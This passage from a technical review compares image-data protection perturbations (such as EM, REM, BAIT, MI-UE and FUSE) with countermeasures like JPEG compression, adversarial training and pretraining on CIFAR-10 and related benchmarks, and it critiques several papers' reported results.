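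Two perturbations that do little damage give an estimate of the missing baseline, the transformer's accuracy on compressed clean data. Without a countermeasure, the transformer scored 67.49% on Hypocritical and 69.86% on TensorClog. JPEG lowered both to about 55%, slightly below the result on EM. Most of the shortfall on EM therefore seems to come from the transformer's lower accuracy and the image detail that JPEG removes. If the OPS result of 62.93% is closer to the true baseline, the remaining poisoning on EM lowers accuracy by about 7 points.

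Grayscale seems to work less well on the transformer for some perturbations, though it isn't clear why. The transformer reached 63.28% on EM with grayscale, so its accuracy on clean grayscale images is probably at least that high. Its accuracy was 18 points lower than this on Deep Confuse and 21 points lower on ShortcutGen, while the convolutional networks did about as well on these two as on EM.

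### Low-pass filtering with a clean baseline

Cai and colleagues did train a transformer on clean data with a countermeasure, though they used their low-pass filter rather than JPEG. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after filtering was, in percent:

| Network | Clean | EM | LSP | TUE | GUE | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.41 | 23.56 | 54.16 | 52.16 | 41.97 | 23.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.49 | 21.03 | 52.82 | 57.01 | 43.02 | 19.26 |
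| VGG-11 | 85.01 | 29.91 | 57.16 | 74.74 | 44.78 | 30.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.10 | 24.51 | 55.12 | 58.26 | 42.98 | 23.96 |
| ViT | 66.16 | 29.63 | 51.99 | 60.58 | 45.08 | 27.01 |

On TUE, the transformer came within 6 points of its accuracy on filtered clean data, while ResNet-18 fell 38 points short. A weaker network has less accuracy to lose, so it is fairer to compare the share of above-chance accuracy each network kept. The transformer kept 90% on TUE, VGG-11 kept 86% and ResNet-18 kept 52%. The transformer kept the largest share on all five perturbations.

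On CIFAR-100, the transformer recovered almost completely from two perturbations, reaching 37.26% on TUE and 37.39% on PUE, compared with 37.87% on filtered clean data. All three figures are low because this network learns little from CIFAR-100 even when the data is clean.

The perturbations may account for part of the large difference between VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on TUE. Each network also served as the surrogate in this test, so the two probably received different perturbations. LSP needs no surrogate, and all five networks scored between 52% and 57% on it.

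### Surrogate mismatch and inductive bias

If perturbations exploit details of the surrogate, they should be weaker against a different network. Cai and colleagues' results allow a partial test, because they also computed perturbations with a ResNet-18 surrogate and trained other networks on them without filtering.

Replacing the matching surrogate with ResNet-18 changed accuracy by about 4 points or less in 12 of 16 cases (EM, TUE, GUE and PUE, each on four networks). The largest change was on TUE, where the transformer's accuracy rose from 15.29% to 26.29%. On EM, the mismatched surrogate instead lowered the transformer's accuracy by 5 points. Surrogate mismatch therefore matters for some perturbations but is a poor general explanation.

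TUE was much weaker against Swin-T, a transformer whose attention is mostly limited to nearby patches. Swin-T scored 49.79% on TUE data generated with a ResNet-18 surrogate, compared with 24.22% on EM and 18.64% on GUE. The ordinary ViT scored 26.29% on the same TUE data, so the weakness does not extend to all transformers. Cai and colleagues did not report Swin-T's accuracy on clean data or generate TUE with a Swin-T surrogate. The result could come from surrogate mismatch, Swin-T's inductive bias, or both.

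TAP and SEP are also much weaker against the transformer in Liu, Zhao and Larson's comparison. Without a countermeasure, the transformer scored 41.32% on TAP, while none of the convolutional networks exceeded about 10%. TAP adds patterns that a trained convolutional surrogate associates with a wrong class, and a transformer may not use the same patterns. Computing TAP with a transformer surrogate would test this explanation. On EM, however, the transformer did worse than all four convolutional networks. Liu, Zhao and Larson found no clear relation between how similar the surrogate and the trained network are and how much damage the perturbation does.

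### The DenseNet-121 exception

Tao and colleagues found that P5, which adds one random pattern per class, lowered the accuracy of VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but did not work against DenseNet-121, so that architecture needed no countermeasure. Surrogate mismatch cannot explain this difference, because P5 uses no surrogate model.

They suggest that DenseNet-121 has a weaker simplicity bias (the tendency to learn the simplest predictive feature and ignore the rest) for random patterns. They did not test this explanation, and other results limit how far it applies. On Shah and colleagues' dataset of handwritten digits joined to photographs of vehicles, DenseNet-121 reached 100% accuracy after ordinary training but fell to 48.8% when the digits were randomised, so it had relied entirely on the digits, the simpler feature. LSP, which also uses random patterns, lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy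 to 19.79% in Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests.

The exception may therefore apply only to faint, fine-grained noise. Tao and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3 levels per colour value if spread evenly. LSP used twice that budget, and its 8-by-8 patches are much smoother.

Tao and colleagues did not try adversarial training on a transformer. Theorem 1 would still apply, but a transformer that gets only 72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 would probably have a high adversarial risk, so the accuracy the theorem guarantees would be low.

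### Pretraining as a source of recovery

Many trainers start from a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own data. Pretraining gives the network features learned from clean images, even if every image in the new dataset is perturbed.

Cai and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Without further training, CLIP can classify CIFAR-10 images by choosing the class name that best matches each one, and it did so with 79.21% accuracy. Fine-tuning only the last block of the image encoder and its pooling layer raised accuracy to 90.52% with clean data and 90.19% with EM data, so the protected images gave 97% of the improvement that clean images did.

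LSP, TUE, GUE and PUE also left accuracy within one point of the clean result. Low-pass filtering lowered the EM result to 87.33%, because there was almost no poisoning left to remove. Cai and colleagues' perturbation, FUSE, lowered accuracy to 86.24%, still 7 points above CLIP without fine-tuning. However, most of the network was frozen, which limited how well it could learn to detect the perturbations.

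Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned every layer of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They also introduced a perturbation called BAIT, designed to work against pretrained networks. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was, in percent:

| Pretrained network | Clean | TUE | REM | EM | LSP | GUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 82.72 | 74.46 | 61.82 | 54.20 | 23.17 | 14.40 |
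| ResNet-50 | 86.48 | 85.68 | 85.06 | 57.54 | 65.00 | 71.42 | 14.82 |
| VGG-11 | 88.39 | 87.67 | 63.32 | 80.90 | 55.63 | 45.77 | 22.14 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17 | 86.30 | 61.05 | 63.31 | 62.66 | 72.31 | 20.32 |

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached only 16.42% on EM and 10.67% on TUE, so pretraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. TUE barely reduced the accuracy of any of the four pretrained networks. Recovery on GUE ranged from 23.17% on ResNet-18 to 72.31% on DenseNet-121.

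Pretraining lowered clean accuracy in this setup too. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% on clean data, about 10 points below what ResNet-18 usually reaches from scratch. Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a low learning rate, which may explain part of the drop. Adversarial training and coarse JPEG lower accuracy by about as much, so pretraining does not always avoid the loss they cause.

Pretrained transformers were more resistant to the perturbations. At least one kept its accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 with TUE, and accuracy stayed above 80% on CIFAR-100 with GUE. Li and colleagues attribute this to richer pretrained features. However, the perturbations came from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so the mismatch between the surrogate and the transformers may also have helped.

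### Why pretrained features bypass the shortcut

A pretrained network already has features that respond to objects. Li and colleagues argue that it can connect these features to the labels instead of relying on the perturbation.

The paper's most direct test replaced the pretrained layers of ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time. Accuracy after training on perturbed data fell steadily as more layers were replaced. On EM data, a pretrained network's weights moved about as far during training as they did on clean data, and much further than those of a network trained from scratch. Large updates alone do not show what a network has learned, but the pretrained network's accuracy on clean test images rose together with its training accuracy.

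Recovery also depends on the pretraining dataset. On EM data, ResNet-18 reached 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. This fits the explanation, since features for reading digits should help less with animals and vehicles. However, Li and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 or SVHN, so some of the difference may come from weaker networks rather than from the perturbation.

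### Freezing the early layers

Wang and colleagues examined trainers who freeze part of a pretrained network. Their ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers, and they froze different combinations before training on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Nothing frozen | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| EM | 18.47 | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 67.12 | 14.57 |
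| REM | 17.25 | 45.76 | 24.83 |
| AR | 13.91 | 79.27 | 12.41 |

Freezing the early blocks recovered far more accuracy than freezing the late ones, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by only about 3 points. The perturbed results in the first column are probably not for a fully fine-tuned network, because they are identical to those the paper reports for training from scratch. This may explain why the column seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who got 61.82% on EM with nothing frozen.

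Wang and colleagues explain the recovery as semantic filtering. They propose that early layers pretrained on natural images respond weakly to the perturbations, because the perturbations' frequencies differ from those of photographs. To measure the response, they compared a layer's features Φ for the clean image x and the perturbed image x + δ:

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}.$$

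In networks trained from scratch on perturbed data, this ratio grew with depth. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers, it stayed low. The clean and perturbed features in the early blocks of these pretrained networks had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

These measurements also fit a simpler explanation. Training from scratch lets the early layers learn to amplify the perturbation, and freezing them prevents this even if they don't filter out anything in particular. Dang and colleagues' staged training slows learning in the early layers without any pretraining, and its partial success may have the same cause. Freezing early layers at random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

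Another experiment further supports the filtering account. Wang and colleagues added classifiers to the early layers during pretraining on CIFAR-100, which pushed those layers to learn features that distinguish objects. Accuracy on EM then rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% when they gave the extra classifiers more weight. But better early features might also raise accuracy on clean data, and the paper gives no clean baseline for this experiment.

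### Perturbations designed for pretrained networks

Li and colleagues found that computing EM with a pretrained surrogate barely helped the protector. A pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 59.84% accuracy, compared with 61.82% for ordinary EM. This is probably because the surrogate can already classify the photographs, so the loss becomes low without a strong perturbation.

BAIT, short for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets", instead requires the perturbation to overrule the photograph. Let x^i be an image of class i, y^i its label and δ^i the perturbation for that class. For two different classes i and j, the protector solves

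$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j\big)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i\big).$$

If the classes are cat and truck, a cat with the truck perturbation has to be classified as a truck. The protector approximates the solution by repeating three steps:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy for one step on images that carry their own class's perturbation and correct label.
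2. Add another class's perturbation to each image, and adjust that perturbation so that the updated copy predicts the other class.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on the correctly paired images.

The protector targets progressively harder wrong classes, starting with the one to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then random ones, and finally the one with the lowest probability. With only the first stage, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%. Each released image keeps its correct label and carries the perturbation for its own class.

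Coarse JPEG still removes most of BAIT's effect. The table gives clean accuracy for the pretrained ResNet-18.

| Training data | No JPEG | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.10 | 82.64 | 80.03 | 75.64 | 73.95 |
| EM | 61.82 | 68.22 | 69.91 | 74.18 | 74.46 |
| TUE | 82.72 | 81.21 | 79.70 | 77.81 | 75.11 |
| GUE | 23.17 | 60.94 | 68.39 | 72.33 | 72.88 |
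| BAIT | 14.40 | 15.91 | 17.12 | 27.48 | 68.08 |

At JPEG quality 10, BAIT's residual is about 6 points, compared with 48 at quality 20. Li and colleagues discount the quality 10 result because it leaves visible artefacts, but a trainer who only wants accuracy can accept them. For EM, JPEG and pretraining together gave 74.46%, less than the roughly 81% that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reaches with JPEG. On TUE, which pretraining had already made almost harmless, JPEG only lowered accuracy.

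Wang and colleagues found that perturbations tailored to particular pretrained weights held accuracy to 28% when the trainer used those weights, but allowed 45% or more when the trainer used different ones. Their perturbation, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), is meant to depend less on the exact weights. While the surrogate trains on the perturbed images, a penalty keeps the correlations between channels in the surrogate's early layers close to those that a frozen reference network computes from the clean images. The penalty is intended to make early layers process the perturbation as they would a natural feature.

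An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on data perturbed with SSC, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for the seven other perturbations tested. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead gave 38.27% accuracy with SSC, and including the extra early classifiers in that pretraining raised it to 47.17%.

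## Perturbations designed to survive adversarial training or JPEG

BAIT and SSC target trainers who start from a pretrained network, while other protectors have tried to defeat adversarial training or JPEG compression directly. For adversarial training, they have to get around Theorem 1, by which the clean loss is at most the adversarial risk whenever the trainer's radius r is at least the protector's budget ε.

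The theorem doesn't apply if the protector uses a budget larger than r, which puts the clean image outside the region that the trainer's attack searches. With a smaller budget the theorem holds, but it helps the trainer only if training reaches a low adversarial risk, so the protector can also try to make the attacked images hard to fit.

### Perturbations that outlast the trainer's attack

REM takes the first route. Fu and colleagues, who introduced it, built the trainer's attack into the protector's own optimisation. Let f′ be the surrogate, θ its weights and ρ the trainer's radius that the protector expects. REM solves

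$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|\xi_i\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(f'(x_i+\delta_i+\xi_i;\theta),y_i).$$

The protector alternates between three steps:

1. Attack the current perturbed images, looking for the change ξ within ρ that most raises the surrogate's loss.
2. Move δ one step in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images x + δ + ξ, and clip it to the budget. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times.
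3. Attack the images once more and update the surrogate's weights on the result.

EM has no maximisation step, so its perturbations only have to keep the loss low when the perturbed images are left unchanged. REM's perturbations have to keep it low after an attack of size ρ, which makes them much slower to compute. Liu, Chen and Zhang needed about 15 hours to compute REM for CIFAR-10 and under half an hour for EM.

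Fu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and tested adversarial training with radii up to 4/255. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later tested REM and several other perturbations over a wider range of radii, all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their table of clean accuracies (in percent) includes stable error-minimising noise (SEM), which replaces REM's inner attack with random noise, and two methods explained below, entangled features and their own mutual-information perturbation (MI-UE).

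| Training data | Ordinary training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 6/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| EM | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
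| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

REM and SEM work against adversarial training with a radius of up to half the protector's perturbation budget, and fail soon after. In a simplified model, if a pattern changes each pixel value by ε and the trainer's attack can cancel r of that, a pattern of size ε − r is left. With ε = 8/255, the remainder is 4/255 at a radius of 4/255, 2/255 at 6/255, and can be zero at 8/255. A trainer who suspects REM can therefore raise the radius to 8/255, which usually lowers accuracy on clean data by about nine points.

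### Why a network can stay nearly linear under attack

The 2023 detection paper by Zhu, Yu and Gao explains what happens when enough of the pattern does remain. Consider two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and a linear rule with weights w that classifies every perturbed image with a score of at least m, so that y_i(w·x̂_i) ≥ m. An attack within an ℓ∞ radius r can lower that score by at most r‖w‖₁. If

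$$m>r\,\|w\|_1,$$

the same rule classifies every point in the region around every training image correctly. Adversarial training can then reach a low loss with a function that is almost linear. Networks tend to settle on simple functions that fit, so the trainer's attack gives the network no reason to learn what the objects look like.

This argument works only if the protector's budget ε exceeds the trainer's radius r. If ε were at most r, each clean image would lie inside the region around its perturbed version, so a linear rule that separated the entire region would also have to classify every clean training image correctly. A linear rule cannot do this on CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier fits only 47.99% of the clean training images in Zhu, Miao and colleagues' tests.

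Separability before the attack poorly predicts which perturbations survive it. In the same tests, a linear classifier fitted to whole perturbed images reached 100% accuracy on TUE, 99.37% on EM and 81.46% on REM. Adversarial training at 4/255 recovers 89.29% accuracy on TUE and 84.29% on EM, but only 39.45% on REM, the least separable of the three. Survival depends on the margin left after the attack, which REM optimises.

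*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) similarly aims for a perturbation that the trainer's attack cannot remove. On CIFAR-10, with a trainer's radius of 8/255, the perturbation lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 0.57%, while the network still classified over 90% of the attacked training images correctly. Ordinary training on the same kind of data gave 13.1% clean accuracy.

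The 0.57% is robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images that an adversary has altered, so it does not show how much clean accuracy a trainer could recover. Theorem 1 limits the damage to clean accuracy but not to robust accuracy, since an attacked clean image can be as far as r + ε from the perturbed one. If a network classified over 90% of the attacked training images correctly, the theorem would guarantee over 90% accuracy on the clean training images for any budget up to r. Inducing noise can therefore ruin clean accuracy in such a network only with a budget above the trainer's radius, as with REM.

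### Making the attacked images hard to classify

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead kept the budget equal to the radius in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* Their perturbation mixes up the features that an adversarially trained network relies on, which they call entangled features. The protector trains a reference network adversarially on clean data, computes the average feature vector μ_y of each class, and then moves each image's features h away from its own class average:

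$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\|_2.$$

A second version pulls the features towards the average of the nearest wrong class. In both versions, images of different classes overlap in the features that survive the trainer's attack, so adversarial risk stays high and the bound becomes loose.

With the budget and the radius both at 8/255, the attack lowered an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Wen and colleagues report that earlier attacks caused about a seventh of that drop in the same setting. Zhu, Miao and colleagues reran the attack and measured a smaller drop of 9.38 points, from 85.10% to 75.72%.

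In the table from Zhu and colleagues, entangled features lower accuracy by 10.57 points at 2/255 and 11.82 at 4/255, compared with clean data at the same radius. Both drops are larger than the one at 8/255, which contradicts their description of the method as ineffective at small radii. The features are weak only against ordinary training, which reached 91.96% accuracy. A trainer who includes an ordinary training run in the comparison can therefore defeat this perturbation by leaving out adversarial training.

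Zhang and colleagues pursue class overlap with a different objective, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. They estimate it from the training set by letting similar images vote on each image's class. With m a ResNet-18 that turns images into feature vectors and s a similarity that falls with distance, the protector maximises

$$1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_c\ \frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\ y_j=c}s\big(m(x'_j),m(x'_i)\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}s\big(m(x'_k),m(x'_i)\big)}.$$

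The fraction is class c's share of the vote. An image adds nothing to the estimated error if its neighbours all belong to one class, and one half if they are evenly split between two classes. The protector maximizes this objective by gradient ascent, clipping each image to stay within the perturbation budget of 8/255.

The paper calls its method provable and proves that small enough steps never push the estimate below its starting value, but this guarantee does not cover the clean accuracy of a network that someone else trains. Adversarial training recovered 74.5% accuracy, about 10 points below its usual result on clean data. Entangled features leave a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues do not give the radius used in adversarial training, and they report no test with JPEG.

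Their more unusual result comes from mixing clean and perturbed data. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM perturbations raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with the Bayes-error perturbations lowered it to 69.68%. With most perturbations, a network can still learn from the clean images in its training set. Liu, Chen and Zhang offer an explanation. They found that after ten epochs of training on perturbed data, the weight updates from perturbed and clean images are nearly perpendicular, so neither undoes the other. Images perturbed to look like a wrong class could plausibly produce updates that conflict with those from clean images, even though shortcut perturbations do not. A drop of 21 points is still surprising when half the data is clean, and it deserves an independent test. A trainer who could detect the perturbed half would get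 higher accuracy by discarding it.

MI-UE makes the features of each class more alike. The protector trains a surrogate on the perturbed images as in EM but chooses the perturbations with a different loss. For image j with features g_j, its main term is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}\exp(g_j\cdot g_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(g_j\cdot g_k/\tau)}\right),$$

where the sums run over the other images in the batch and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. The loss is low when an image's features resemble those of its own class and differ from those of the rest. A smaller term penalises distances between features. Without the main term, ordinary training reached 51.65%, and without the distance term it reached 10.09%, so similarity does nearly all the work.

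MI-UE resists adversarial training better than any other perturbation in the table across the whole range of radii. At 6/255, it limits accuracy to 45.55%, compared with 81.91% for REM. At 8/255, where Theorem 1 applies, its residual is 14.54 points. This is the largest radius tested, and accuracy was still rising, up 25 points from the previous radius. A slightly larger radius might recover more, but the gain would have to exceed the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, which grows with the radius.

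The theory behind MI-UE explains this resistance less well than it explains the damage under ordinary training. At a radius of 8/255, the estimated mutual information is 0.704 for clean data, 0.631 for EM and 0.613 for MI-UE. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point between clean data and EM, where the estimate drops by 0.073. It falls a further 14 points between EM and MI-UE, although the drop in the estimate is only a quarter as large.

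### Optimising through JPEG

A protector who expects compression can include it in the surrogate's input. Let J be compression followed by decompression. The EM update then becomes

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(J(x'_t)),y))\big).$$

The obstacle is the rounding step, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value the same, which makes the gradient zero. Differentiable versions of JPEG replace rounding with a smooth function. One common choice for a coefficient u, already divided by its quantisation step, is

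$$\mathrm{round}(u)+\big(u-\mathrm{round}(u)\big)^3.$$

Its slope is 3(u − round(u))², which is 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers and zero at a whole number. The optimiser therefore receives large gradients for coefficients near a rounding threshold and almost none for the many fine-detail coefficients that start near zero.

Liu, Zhao and Larson adapted EM in this way in their 2023 comparison. The change did not help the protector at the usual budget of 8/255, where JPEG still restored accuracy to 83.11%, slightly above the 81.50% it reaches on ordinary EM. With a budget of 16/255, a version adapted to both grayscale and JPEG limited the restored accuracy to about 30%.

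Rounding may explain why the budget mattered so much. At quality 10, a brightness coefficient that starts at zero survives only if the perturbation moves it by at least half its quantisation step, and that half-step is 25 or more depending on the frequency. With a budget of 8 levels, the squares of all 64 changes in a block can add up to at most 64², which is enough to push at most four coefficients past the threshold, using the frequencies with the smallest steps. Doubling the budget raises the limit to 128², enough for twelve. These counts are only a rough guide, because coefficients already near a rounding boundary need smaller changes, but they show that knowing about JPEG is of little use to a protector whose budget is too small to exploit it.

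PIL, the linear-surrogate perturbation, resists moderate compression without having been prepared for it. Liu, Chen and Zhang first train a linear classifier f_lin on clean images. They then choose δ to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f_{lin}(\delta),y)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{lin}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

with λ = 0.9, and release x − δ. The first term makes the perturbation alone predict the label. The second removes from the released image whatever the linear classifier could have used, by pushing its output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Because the protector subtracts δ, the trainer's network learns a negative relation between δ and the label.

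PIL's residual is still 19 points at JPEG quality 20, but it falls to about 7 at quality 10. Adversarial training works better. At a radius of 4/255, it reached 83.36% accuracy on PIL, only 3 points below clean data at the same radius. Liu, Chen and Zhang consider this a practical victory for the protector, because making the perturbation takes 40 seconds and adversarial training takes much longer. They have a fair point about the extra time, but the perturbation does little to stop a trainer willing to spend that time. They suggest adding REM's inner attack to PIL but have not tried it.

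MI-UE has the opposite weakness. JPEG at quality 10 recovers 81.93% accuracy, against 83.12% on clean data, and quality 20 gives 85.26%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised countermeasures remain a problem for MI-UE. However, their JPEG test may have been unusually favourable to the trainer. At quality 30 it gave 86.30% on EM, while two other groups got about 71%. Image shortcut squeezing, the procedure Zhu and colleagues cite, also includes grayscale conversion, which would explain the high EM figure if they applied it. JPEG alone could therefore be less effective against MI-UE than these results suggest.

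### FUSE and the missing control

FUSE has the strongest claims of the recent perturbations. Cai and colleagues train a small network that takes an image and outputs its perturbation, within a budget of 8/255. At each training step they delete a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image and require the surrogate to predict the label from what is left. A perturbation that depended on one band would fail whenever that band disappeared. They also reward an even spread of the perturbation's power over frequencies, measured by the entropy

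$$H=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

where P(u, v) is the share of power at frequency (u, v).

The method also links coarse and fine detail. It uses the surrogate's prediction from the high frequencies as the target for its prediction from the low frequencies, and a penalty keeps the two parts similarly close to the clean image. After low-pass filtering, accuracy was 10.13% with the full method, 15.13% without the entropy term, and 17.00% without the link between frequency bands. Removing random masking had a much larger effect, raising accuracy to 57.35%.

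Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as staying near random guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities. On CIFAR-10 this holds only for light compression. With JPEG and the low-pass filter together, their figures are:

| Training data | Quality 10 | Quality 20 | Quality 30 | Quality 50 | Quality 70 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.24 | 84.40 | 85.05 | 86.09 | 87.25 | 87.90 |
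| PUE | 54.84 | 45.99 | 43.78 | 31.73 | 27.40 | 23.76 |
| FUSE | 54.56 | 35.16 | 31.60 | 25.41 | 18.90 | 10.98 |

FUSE is more resistant than PUE, an earlier perturbation, at quality 20 and above, but not at quality 10. Even at quality 10, its residual of almost 28 points is much larger than those of EM, TAP or MI-UE. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, FUSE kept accuracy between 2.8% and 9.5% at every quality, compared with 54.6% to 62.3% for clean data. This is consistent with JPEG's general weakness at restoring learnability on large photographs.

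The adversarial training result is harder to accept. Cai and colleagues report a test accuracy of 10.80%, 60 points below the figure for MI-UE at a radius of 8/255. They do not give the radius used for adversarial training. If it was 8/255 and the network did as badly on the clean training images as on the test images, Theorem 1 implies that the network failed to fit the data it was trained on, doing about as well as if it always predicted the same class.

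FUSE's resistance is more surprising given the size of its perturbation. Over 100 images, Cai and colleagues measured a mean squared change of 0.000166 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a typical value changes by about 3.3 levels out of the permitted 8. EM's changes are nearly as large, at about 3.2 levels, and adversarial training removes them almost completely. FUSE's resistance would therefore have to come from the pattern's shape.

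One possible explanation is that the trainer's radius was much smaller than the perturbation budget. MI-UE, for example, holds accuracy to 17.39% at a radius of 2/255. Alternatively, FUSE may make attacked images extremely hard to fit, or the training run may have collapsed for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, such as too high a learning rate. Adversarial training on clean data with the same code would help distinguish the last explanation from the other two, because a faulty setup would fail there too.

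The FUSE paper lists 84.99% for clean data, but Cai and colleagues probably copied that figure, like those for EM, LSP and AR, from Liu, Zhao and Larson's 2023 results. Its table gives 10.16% for EM without a countermeasure, while its main results give 16.42%. Copying baselines does little harm when the setups match, but here it leaves the FUSE figure without a control. Until someone publishes the radius, the accuracy on attacked training images and a clean run, 10.80% is weak evidence that FUSE defeats adversarial training.

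### How well results agree between groups

Zhu and colleagues appear to have run adversarial training themselves, since their figures differ from the published ones and include a clean baseline at every radius. But their results for another countermeasure, D-VAE, on clean, EM and REM data are the same as those in the original D-VAE paper, so they may have copied at least some of their other baselines.

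Two groups tested several of the same perturbations at the same radii. Each cell gives clean accuracy in percent, first from Zhu and colleagues and then from Liu, Chen and Zhang.

| Training data | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.95 / 88.31 | 89.77 / 86.41 | 85.10 / 80.59 |
| REM | 30.64 / 29.01 | 39.45 / 42.84 | 85.99 / 82.67 |
| EM | 52.81 / 87.04 | 84.29 / 85.91 | 84.57 / 80.21 |
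| TAP | 22.48 / 80.56 | 88.14 / 83.93 | 82.70 / 77.77 |
| AR | 92.45 / 71.07 | 89.81 / 73.11 | 84.54 / 71.72 |

REM's resistance at small radii and failure at 8/255 replicate well across groups. At 2/255, however, the groups' results differ by 34 points for EM and 58 for TAP, and their results for AR differ by 13 to 21 points at every radius. One group's result at a single radius can therefore be far from what another would find. These differences may arise because the groups used different versions of a perturbation or different training schedules.

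This matters for PIL, MI-UE, FUSE and the Bayes-error perturbation, because none of the four papers tests the other three perturbations. All four use a budget of 8/255, which makes them easier to compare, but the evidence for each one's resistance comes from the paper that introduced it. Official code is available for PIL, MI-UE and the Bayes-error method, so testing those three together would be fairly easy.

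### What an adaptive trainer could still try

A protector must choose a perturbation before release, while the trainer can try several countermeasures in turn. Against MI-UE, orthogonal projection recovers only 19.29% and UEraser 67.14%. Diffusion purification with AVATAR recovers 86.18% but needs a model trained on clean images. D-VAE doesn't need one and recovers 84.86%. A trainer who tried only adversarial training would greatly overestimate how well MI-UE protects the data.

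FUSE has been tested against fewer kinds of countermeasure. It resisted D-VAE, projection and the combination of noise and augmentation, but Cai and colleagues do not report results for grayscale conversion, channel shuffling, UEraser or diffusion purification. JPEG below quality 10 is also worth testing, since accuracy on FUSE rises by 19 points when quality drops from 20 to 10. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, lowering quality from 10 to 6 reduced accuracy on clean data by only 4.6 points, so there is room to compress further if accuracy on FUSE keeps rising.

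If adversarial training makes no initial progress on FUSE, the trainer could begin with a radius near zero and raise it gradually, or start from a network already adversarially trained on other images. Accuracy on the attacked training images would show whether this worked. A trainer could also compress the images first and then train adversarially at a small radius, so that neither method has to remove the entire perturbation. The drawbacks of the two methods would partly add up, and the four papers do not test the combination.

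Clean images help the trainer against FUSE, as they do against older perturbations. With half of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy was 92.28%, compared with 92.42% from the clean half alone. With 90% perturbed, it was still 82.93%. The protected images added almost nothing to accuracy in either case, but they did not stop the trainer from building a usable classifier.
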